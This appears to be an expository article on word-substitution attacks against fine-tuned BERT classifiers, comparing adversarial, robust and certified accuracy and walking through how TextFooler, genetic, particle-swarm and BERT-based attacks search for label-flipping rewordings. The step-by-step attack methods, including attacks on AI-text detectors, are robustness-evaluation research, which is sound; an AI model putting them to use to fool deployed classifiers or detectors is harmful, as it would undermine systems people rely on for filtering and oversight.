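# The gap between adversarial accuracy and certified robustness in fine-tuned language models such as BERT

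## Adversarial, robust and certified accuracy

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy both measure how often the classifier stays correct when someone replaces words with near-synonyms to fool it. To measure adversarial accuracy, a tester runs a search for harmful replacements, called an attack, and counts the examples that the attack fails to break. Certified accuracy counts only the examples for which a mathematical proof rules out every harmful replacement. The classifier's true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most its adversarial accuracy and at least its certified accuracy. The two figures can come within a percentage point of each other for small networks trained with the proof in mind, but the gap is usually wide for BERT and its relatives, which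 practitioners are far more likely to use.

### BERT and fine-tuning

Google released BERT, a neural network for reading text, in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) train it in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no human labels. Software picks 15% of the word pieces in passages from Wikipedia and a large collection of books, hides most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the originals well from the text on both sides. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The developer adds one new output layer and adjusts all the weights, old and new. The standard model has 110 million weights, yet fine-tuning it took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one of Google's machine-learning processors, or a few hours on a graphics card.

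Models of this kind are still widely used. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists search, filtering training data for larger models, and scoring model outputs among their uses. It also notes that fine-tuned versions often match much larger generative models on well-defined tasks at a fraction of the cost.

BERT splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually a single piece, and a rarer one becomes several. Each piece has its own learned vector, a list of 768 numbers in the standard model. The network adds to this vector a second one for the piece's position and a third for which of two passages it belongs to, since some tasks compare a pair of texts. Every input starts with a special marker. After the last layer, the output layer computes one score per label from the marker's vector, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. Attackers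 replace words rather than pieces, so a single replacement can change the number of pieces in the sentence and shift the position of every piece after it.

BERT passes its input through twelve transformer layers with the same structure. Each layer begins with attention, which computes, for every position, a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Changing one word can therefore affect every other position within a single layer. A small two-layer feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After each of these two parts, the layer adds the part's input to its output and applies layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard average and spread. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) gives this as the order in BERT, and a tutorial, *Attention mechanisms in neural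 networks* (2026), writes the step as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where Sublayer is either attention or the feed-forward network. A proof about BERT's answers has to account for all of these operations in all twelve layers.

### The perturbation set

Changing one word can flip a label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on film reviews. It correctly classified a review beginning "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but classified it as positive when they replaced "found" with "discovered".

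To measure this sort of failure, the tester must first fix which replacements count. Write the input as a sequence of words x = x₁, x₂, …, x_L. For each position i, the substitution set S(x,i) contains the words allowed there, the original word xᵢ included. The perturbation set is the product of these sets, that is, every sentence that results from choosing one word from each:

B(x) = S(x,1) × S(x,2) × … × S(x,L)

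The size of the perturbation set is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*). If "a great film" allows one choice for the first word, three for the second and two for the third, the perturbation set has six sentences.

Film reviews have too many variants to check one by one. Jia and colleagues let each word be replaced by at most eight neighbours from a space of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart, and they discard neighbours that a language model scores as too unlikely in context. A review with 33 replaceable words, each with eight neighbours, has more than 10³¹ variants. The median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, has 10³¹, and the largest has 10²⁷¹. A computer checking a billion variants a second would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ years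 for the median review, over 20,000 times the age of the universe.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly for every sentence in the perturbation set. A single mislabelled sentence among 10³¹ makes the example count as a failure, and nobody can check inputs of this length by listing every variant. Enumeration works only when the texts are short and the tester caps the number of replacements (this cap is the radius). Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, counted the variants of single sentences from film reviews. With synonyms, a sentence in their test set had at most 49 variants at a radius of one word, 674 at two and 5,136 at three. With keyboard typos, the maximum at a radius of three characters was 1,436,026.

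### Two limits and the gap between them

The ordering of the three accuracies follows from their definitions. Take one test example. If it has a valid certificate, then the classifier is right on every sentence in the perturbation set, so the example is robust. If the example is robust, the perturbation set contains no sentence that the classifier gets wrong, and an attack that stays inside the set has nothing to find, so the example survives. The certified examples are thus a subset of the robust ones, and the robust ones a subset of the survivors. Dividing by the number of test examples gives

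certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy

The unaltered sentence belongs to its own perturbation set, so none of the three can exceed clean accuracy, the ordinary score on unaltered text.

The gap is adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy. Adding and subtracting robust accuracy splits it in two:

gap = (adversarial − robust) + (robust − certified)

Neither bracket can be negative. The first counts examples for which a harmful sentence exists but the attack missed it, so it measures the weakness of the attack. The second counts robust examples that the proof method could not certify, so it measures the looseness of the proof.

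Normally only the sum is known, but Huang and colleagues could isolate the first bracket because their perturbation sets were small enough to check in full. A one-layer network trained on examples that an attack had altered with typos kept 74.9% accuracy against that attack, but only 25.8% when they tried every combination of up to three typos. The weakness of the attack accounts for the 49.1-point difference. About two thirds of the sentences that the network classified correctly under attack failed the full check. A similar network, trained the same way against synonyms, scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% under the full check. Judged by adversarial accuracy alone, the two networks would have seemed about equally robust. The attack most likely missed more errors with typos because it had to search a space hundreds of times larger.

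For full-length reviews, Jia and colleagues report only adversarial and certified accuracy. The table gives their results for three ways of training a small convolutional network, which reads text through a sliding window of a few words.

| Training | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 points |
| With randomly reworded copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9 points |
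| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8 points |

In the last row, training minimized a proved upper bound on the worst-case error, and the adversarial and certified accuracies are close enough to nearly determine the true robust accuracy. The middle row is much harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues note that a stronger attack might have lowered the 35.2%, or that the proof might be loose, and the data don't show which is true. The gap in the top row is fairly small only because the attack succeeded on nearly every example, which left little uncertainty. A narrow gap therefore means that the robust accuracy is known precisely, even if it is very low.

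### Figures that do not belong together

The ordering is guaranteed only if both figures come from the same model, the same test examples and the same perturbation set. Published comparisons often break this condition, and sometimes they show certified accuracy above adversarial accuracy, which would otherwise be impossible.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, attacked an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. They also reported a certified accuracy of 87.35%, which makes the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy about minus 67 points. The gap cannot be negative when both numbers describe the same classifier and the same set of allowed changes. Both numbers can be right here because the certificate belongs to a different classifier, which takes a vote over BERT's answers on many randomly reworded copies of the review. The certificate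 also covers synonym sets that Ye and colleagues built themselves, while the attack they used, TextFooler, ordinarily picks synonyms by its own rules. As they point out, no attack within those synonym sets can push the voting classifier's accuracy below 87.35%, but this guarantee does not apply to the ordinary BERT.

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a small network that sorts questions by topic. Their results table gives the same 90.7% as the network's accuracy under one particular attack, so it is an adversarial accuracy, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy and doesn't prove robustness. They also computed it on 1,000 questions that the network already classified correctly, whereas its clean accuracy on the full test set is 63.3%. Adjusted for the full test set, the figure is roughly 57% (0.907 × 63.3%).

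Adversarial accuracies from different papers cannot safely be compared. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, found that earlier studies of defences had used different sources of synonyms and different limits on both the share of words an attacker could change and the number of model queries. Accuracy under attack fell as they allowed more synonyms per word, though it fell little further beyond 50. Even with these limits fixed, a fine-tuned BERT with 94.5% clean accuracy scored 19.1% under the TextFooler attack and 23.5% under TextBugger. Both numbers are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower one is more informative. A tester can get a tighter bound by running several attacks and counting only the examples on which all of them fail.

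### An example with 100 sentences

In an invented example, a tester evaluates a fine-tuned BERT on 100 sentences, keeping the model, sentences and perturbation set fixed. BERT labels 90 of the unaltered sentences correctly. An attack finds a harmful rewording for 60 of those, leaving 30, and a proof method certifies 5 of the 30.

| Outcome | Sentences | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when unaltered | 10 | No |
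| Right when unaltered, broken by the attack | 60 | No |
| Survived the attack, no certificate | 25 | Undecided |
| Certified | 5 | Yes |

Adversarial accuracy is 30% and certified accuracy is 5%, and the 25-point gap between them consists of the 25 undecided sentences. Robust accuracy could be anything from 5% to 30%. If it were 12%, 18 points of the gap would be due to the attack and 7 to the proof. If it were 27%, the split would be 3 and 22. The tester would want a stronger attack in the first case and a tighter proof in the second, but cannot tell from these figures which case applies. If a better attack then broke ten more sentences, the gap would shrink to 15 points even though the classifier's robustness had not changed.

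Of the 95 sentences that lack a certificate, 70 are known failures and the other 25 may or may not be vulnerable, so it would be a mistake to report all 95 as vulnerable. The usual proof methods compute a range that contains every score the classifier could produce on the perturbation set, along with some scores that no actual sentence produces. When the wrong label wins somewhere in that range, it may be winning only on those spurious scores. Huang and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way that classified every synonym variant correctly for 69.8% of their test sentences. Their proof method, interval bound propagation, still failed to certify most examples for networks that had not been trained for it.

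The opposite mistake is to call the 30 survivors safe. An attack examines only a minute part of the perturbation set, and sentences that fool the model can be rare enough for a careless search to miss. Yang and colleagues attacked a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews and succeeded on more than 89.7% of the reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the reviews, a randomly chosen variant kept the correct label with a probability above 0.9, so testing a handful of random rewordings would have revealed very few of the model's failures.

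## How word-substitution attacks work and how far BERT's accuracy falls

Random rewording seldom finds sentences that fool BERT, so an attack has to guide its search. It sends altered sentences to the classifier (each one is a query) and measures how the classifier's confidence in the correct label changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack of this type that later work usually uses as a baseline.

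### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler does not need the classifier's weights, design or training data. It needs only the predicted label and a confidence score for each label. It begins by working out which words matter most. Write F_y(x) for the confidence in the correct label y on the sentence x, and x∖i for the same sentence without its i-th word. The importance of that word is

I(i) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖i)

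If deleting the word is enough to change the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new label, which pushes the word up the ranking. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" and takes the remaining words in order of importance. For each word, it does the following:

1. It fetches up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in the kind of word-vector space that Jia and colleagues used, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
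2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original, using a separate network that turns whole sentences into vectors. It discards candidates that make the sentence too dissimilar.
4. It queries the classifier with every candidate that is left. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one that best preserves the sentence's similarity to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

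If the list runs out before the label flips, the example counts as a survivor.

One of the reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed how a recurrent network classified the review, from negative to positive, by replacing three words. The table shows the actual replacements, but its numbers are invented to illustrate how such a search could go, starting from a confidence of 0.96 in "negative".

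| Word | Drop in confidence when deleted | Candidates left after filtering | Replacement | Confidence in "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.26 | 9 | engineered | 0.81 |
| situations | 0.11 | 12 | circumstances | 0.66 |
| totally | 0.08 | 7 | fully | 0.45 |

With two labels, a confidence below 0.5 means that the model predicts the other label. The search took 41 queries: one for the original review, 12 for the deletions and 28 for the candidates.

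Much of the attack's effect comes from the order in which it replaces words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, a fine-tuned BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on one-sentence film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The sentence filter weakens the attack by limiting which replacements it can use. Without the filter, accuracy on the same reviews fell to 6.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries. The filter is meant to preserve meaning, though researchers dispute how well it does so. It also complicates comparison with a certificate. Because the filter judges whole sentences, it may allow a replacement alongside some changes and reject it alongside others, so the sentences TextFooler may use are not simply every combination of the substitutions available for each word.

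These were the original results for fine-tuned BERT, from 1,000 test examples per dataset:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
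| AG News (four news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (the same task, more varied text) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Pre-training gave BERT some advantage over older networks. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network to 0.0% and a recurrent one to 0.3%, with about half as many queries as it needed against BERT.

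### Other searches and other sources of words

TextFooler is greedy. It decides on each word once and never revisits the decision, so it can miss a pair of replacements that changes the label only in combination, if neither looks promising alone. A genetic algorithm can recover from a poor early choice. The one in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced. In each of up to 20 rounds, it selects pairs of copies, favouring those closest to the wrong label, and combines each pair by taking every word at random from one of the two. It then replaces one more word in each new copy. Against a recurrent network, this attack changed the predicted label of 97% of film reviews, while applying the same replacement step greedily did so for 52%.

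Particle-swarm search also keeps a group of altered texts. It records the best version found so far of each text, and the best in the whole group. In each round, it may copy words from either of these into a text, and it also makes some random replacements. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) combined this search with HowNet, a dictionary that labels each sense of a word with basic units of meaning. Words that share the same units can replace each other. HowNet provided 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with three or four from word vectors or from WordNet, a database of synonyms.

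The swarm attack changed BERT's prediction on 98.7% of the texts it had classified correctly in IMDB, 91.2% in SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and 78.9% in SNLI. To do this, it replaced 3.7%, 8.2% and 11.7% of the words. Both the larger choice of substitutes and the search method contributed to this success. When Zang and colleagues took all substitutes from word vectors, a greedy search succeeded on 62.5% of the IMDB reviews, the genetic algorithm on 87.5% and the swarm on 93.6%.

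*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ranked greedy search but takes its replacement words from BERT itself. The attack feeds the sentence to a pre-trained BERT and collects the most probable words at each position. It leaves the original word visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess. A single pass supplies candidates for the whole sentence, and for sentiment tasks the attack then removes known antonyms. The paper compares the attack with the genetic attack on fine-tuned BERT models whose clean accuracies matched those in the table above, except on Yelp, where the paper's model had a clean accuracy of 95.6%.

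| Dataset | BERT-Attack: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | Genetic attack: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| Yelp | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| AG News | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| Fake news | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |
| SNLI | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |
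| MultiNLI | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 | 21.8% | 18.2% | 692 |

The genetic algorithm's figures for IMDB and fake news come from only 50 texts each, but it was clearly much slower than the other attacks. An average IMDB review took 43 minutes with the genetic algorithm, compared with 42 seconds with TextFooler and 16 seconds with BERT-Attack.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word to be replaced, uses BERT to generate candidates, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. With replacements alone, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 95% to 31% on Yelp, from 85% to 46% on IMDB and from 85.3% to 44.1% on MR. TextFooler lowered the same classifiers' accuracy further on six of the seven datasets. When BAE could also insert words, accuracy fell much further, to 16% on IMDB, but insertions change the length of the text and so fall outside the perturbation set.

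Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews was 32% under the TextFooler attack, while Jin and colleagues had found 13.6%. Garg and Ramakrishnan used a different sample of reviews and a different fine-tuned copy of BERT, which was less accurate on unaltered reviews.

### What an attacker must know, and what it costs

All of these attacks can run without access to the classifier's internals, but they need its confidence scores. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still succeed. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that picks 30% of the words at random and swaps in synonyms until the label flips. It then restores original words wherever the label stays flipped, and uses a genetic algorithm to improve the remaining substitutions.

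An attacker who has the model's weights can rank words by gradient, which measures how strongly each word affects the output, instead of querying the model with each word deleted. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, tested both rankings on BERT with Yelp reviews and the same permitted substitutes. Ranking by deletion succeeded on 33.7% of the reviews at 189 queries each, and ranking by gradient succeeded on 33.2% at 55 queries each, so access to the weights mostly reduced the number of queries here.

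Attacking a different model and reusing the results works less well. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues had altered to fool a recurrent network. A serious attacker therefore wants to query the target itself, and the number of queries depends on the search. For a text with W words and T substitutes per word, Yoo and colleagues give these growth rates, where p is the size of the population and g the number of rounds:

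| Search | Queries grow in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Greedy with ranked words (TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE) | W × T |
| Greedy, reconsidering every word at each step | W² × T |
| Beam search, which keeps the b best sentences at each step | b × W² × T |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T |

Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of model queries in a ranked search and quadruples it in a beam search. In the genetic algorithm, the number of queries does not grow with length, but with 60 sentences and 20 rounds it is high even for a short text.

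### Newer encoders and larger models

The figures so far date from 2018 to 2020, but simple substitutions still break BERT-type classifiers in more recent experiments, and larger language models often do no better. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked six models using a ranked greedy search and WordNet synonyms, with no limit on the number of words changed. They report success rates, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes a model to misclassify. Multiplying clean accuracy by (1 − success rate) gives the adversarial accuracies below, rounded to whole points.

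| Model | IMDB before | IMDB after | Queries | Yelp before | Yelp after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 92% | 1% | 425 | 97% | 2% |
| DeBERTa (a later BERT-type encoder) | 94% | 28% | 303 | 99% | 5% |
| GPT-2 | 94% | 9% | 593 | 96% | 4% |
| GPT-Neo | 93% | 2% | 462 | 97% | 3% |
| T5 | 90% | 1% | 412 | 97% | 25% |
| Llama 3 | 92% | 2% | 430 | – | – |

Llama 3, a generative model many times the size of DistilBERT, held up no better on film reviews. DeBERTa did well on IMDB but lost almost all of that advantage on Yelp, while T5 did well on Yelp but not on IMDB. GPT-2 kept 9% accuracy on IMDB only because the attack's search was weak. When Belde and colleagues changed the order in which the attack chose words, its success rate rose from 90% to 99% with fewer queries, and GPT-2's accuracy fell to about 1%. DeBERTa's accuracy barely changed under any of their searches,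 so its advantage on IMDB is more convincing, at least against WordNet synonyms.

Earlier comparisons also found little benefit from size. BERT-Attack cut the accuracy of BERT-large, which has about three times as many weights as the standard model, to 12.4% on IMDB and 8.2% on Yelp, one to three points above the standard model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested classifiers fine-tuned from two families of generative models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Its attack, GCG, adds a computer-chosen string to the input without changing the existing words, so it tests a different weakness. Larger models were more robust on only some tasks, and size made even less difference in Qwen2.5, the newer family.

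The evidence on newer pre-training is mixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports that further fine-tuning reduced robustness in all eight pairs of models with BERT's architecture. It increased robustness in the two pairs based on Electra, which is pre-trained to spot words that another network has swapped in, but two pairs are limited evidence. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, as a detector of AI-written text. The detector had already been trained on attacked examples, and it coped well with simple character changes. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it caught only 53.3% of AI-written texts after a mixture of word-level attacks. These results aren't comparable with the accuracies above, but they give no sign that the redesign solved the problem.

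Some reports of complete resistance to attack rest on very few examples. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports a 0% success rate for BERT-Attack against RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pre-training. But RoBERTa had misclassified 13 of the 20 texts before any attack, which left only seven to attack. Seven failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 35%. In the same experiments, BERT's accuracy fell from 48% to 3% on a task with two labels. Because 48% is no better than chance on such a task, the fall is little evidence of how a properly fine-tuned BERT would perform under attack.

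Results against one type of attack may also not carry over to another. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a BERT-type detector of malicious web requests that withstood four query-only attacks reasonably well but did much worse against an attack that used its gradients. TextFooler was the least successful of the attacks, so a tester who ran only TextFooler would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

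Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, built a genetic attack that picks substitutes to suit the surrounding words. It cut standard BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, using an average of 133 queries per text. BAE cut the same classifier's accuracy to 36.5% with 63 queries. But the new attack has no part-of-speech or similarity filter. It changed about 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE, and sometimes replaced "the" with "per". Some of its extra success must come from this freedom. A newer attack does not always do more damage, though. On AG News, this one left BERT at 73.2%, whereas TextFooler had cut another copy of BERT to 12.5% in 2019.

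### Why the result depends on the search budget

An attack that fails has checked only the sentences it tried. Suppose that a fraction p of the variants of a review fools the model, and an attack tries q of them at random. The probability that it misses every harmful one is

(1 − p)^q

If one in a million of a review's 10³¹ variants is harmful, 10²⁵ variants are harmful, but 1,000 random queries still have a 99.9% chance of missing them all, and 62,000 queries have a 94% chance. Guided searches do far better than random ones, but they also stop after a limited number of queries and can't guarantee that the variants they skipped are harmless.

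Adversarial accuracy can only fall or stay level as the query budget grows, because a longer run of the same search includes everything the shorter run tried. To measure how much the choice of search matters, Yoo and colleagues fixed the allowed substitutions and ran different searches against the same fine-tuned BERT without a cap on queries. The table gives the share of attacked Yelp reviews for which the attack failed, with the average number of queries in brackets.

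| Search | Substitutes from word vectors | From WordNet | From HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked as in TextFooler | 66.3% (189) | 45.7% (238) | 8.1% (364) |
| Greedy, reconsidering every word | 60.5% (810) | 36.8% (1,480) | 6.8% (3,668) |
| Beam search, eight sentences kept | 57.3% (5,546) | 32.7% (9,674) | 4.4% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.4% (5,098) | 37.9% (8,257) | 10.7% (11,015) |
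| Particle swarm | 52.8% (20,279) | 25.1% (28,971) | 3.4% (62,346) |

Entries in the same column differ only in the search method. With WordNet synonyms, TextFooler's type of search overstated the share of examples that survive by at least 20 percentage points. The drop from 66.3% to 8.1% across the top row, by contrast, comes mostly from allowing more words. Papers that introduce a new search often also introduce new substitution rules, as Yoo and colleagues point out, which makes it hard to tell how much the search itself improved.

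A large number of queries does not guarantee a good search either. The genetic algorithm used more than five times as many queries as the fuller greedy search on WordNet synonyms but succeeded on slightly fewer reviews. Singh and colleagues found in trial runs that their own genetic attack stopped improving after 20 rounds. This may mean that no harmful sentence is left, or equally that the search is stuck. Testers can also inherit a search budget from their tools. The toolkit *TextAttack* (2020) ships its version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack with the original limits of 60 sentences and 20 rounds.

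For short texts, a stronger search takes little computation in absolute terms and can make many more attacks succeed. On MR, with HowNet substitutes, TextFooler's type of search failed on 46.4% of the attacked sentences, using an average of 59 queries. A beam search failed on 18.8% with 632 queries, and the particle swarm failed on 17.6% with 2,039.

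## Whether the substituted sentences keep their meaning

BERT looks far more fragile when an attack can use HowNet's larger sets of substitutes. This is evidence of a weakness only if the extra sentences still fit their original labels, and human readers have found that many do not.

### How the sets are built

Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors lie close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced a correction that pulls the vectors of known synonyms together and pushes those of antonyms apart. It is also designed to preserve the distances between words in the original space, so that a word's neighbours move with it, as *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) explains. TextFooler's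 50 neighbours and the eight that Jia and colleagues allow both come from this corrected space.

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS, a greedy attack that uses WordNet, pools the lists. The only good substitute for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" is "commend", but the pool also contains "urge" and "advocate", from another sense of the word. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news articles to fool BERT. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% came from a wrong sense.

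They also drew 30 candidates from other sources for each word that TextFooler had replaced. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
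| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The last column probably makes the sets look worse than they are. Chiang and Lee classified the words using only WordNet, so a reasonable near-synonym that WordNet doesn't list counts as "everything else". They did not ask people to rate those words. A list of eight neighbours should also contain fewer stray words than a list of 30.

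### What the similarity filters miss

Attacks use similarity thresholds to remove bad candidates. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the original word, because these are often closer to the original than right-sense synonyms are. A higher threshold therefore favours swaps such as "film" to "films".

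Sentence similarity is also a weak check. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that the sentence encoder used in TextFooler gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news article, antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even replacing words with random common ones left the score at roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often set their thresholds around 0.85 or lower. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review research papers, still cites similarities above 0.98 as evidence that TextFooler and BERT-Attack preserve the papers' meaning.

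Whether a substituted sentence keeps its meaning also depends on how the attack applies its threshold. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that the TextFooler code compared each new version of a sentence with the previous version rather than the original, so a series of small changes could add up to a large one. When they compared every version with the original, using the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

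### How readers judge the altered sentences

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how far they agreed that an attack's changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler replaced "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike".

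Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds of 0.90 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. They added a grammar checker and attacked BERT again.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter version | Success rate, original | Success rate, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
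| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop. Without it, the attack success rate on IMDB returned to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

Hauser and colleagues reached a harsher verdict by rating single swaps. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, each with a few words of context, and asked on a seven-point scale whether the meaning survived. They counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack as valid only if all its swaps were. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

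Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, q was 24%, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word and a 1.4% chance if it changes three. The estimated share of valid attacks across all lengths was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's statement that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula treats swaps in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the formula, if anything, overestimates the share of valid attacks, because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. But if good swaps cluster in certain texts, the formula may underestimate that share, which could be as high as 24% for three-word attacks. The 96% to 99% range is therefore much less certain than the ratings of single swaps.

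Other studies used a more lenient test, checking only whether readers still gave the altered text its original label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks. Readers chose the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) collected sentiment ratings for IMDB reviews that four attacks had altered to fool RoBERTa. The table compares these results with the ratings of single swaps.

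| Attack | Source of words | Single swaps that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts given the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Successful attacks that keep the sentiment (Mozes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 24% | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic, faster version | Counter-fitted vectors | – | 84.2% | 86% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% | – |
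| Particle swarm | HowNet | – | 63.5% | 82% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 7% | 71.1% | – |
| BAE | BERT | 3% | 55.4% | 82% |

Counter-fitted vectors do best in every column. HowNet, which made BERT look most fragile, does considerably worse. Language-model proposals often fit the sentence but change its meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that uses such proposals and also deletes words. Judges found that 7% of its examples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the examples targeted a model already trained to resist attacks, which may have forced more drastic edits.

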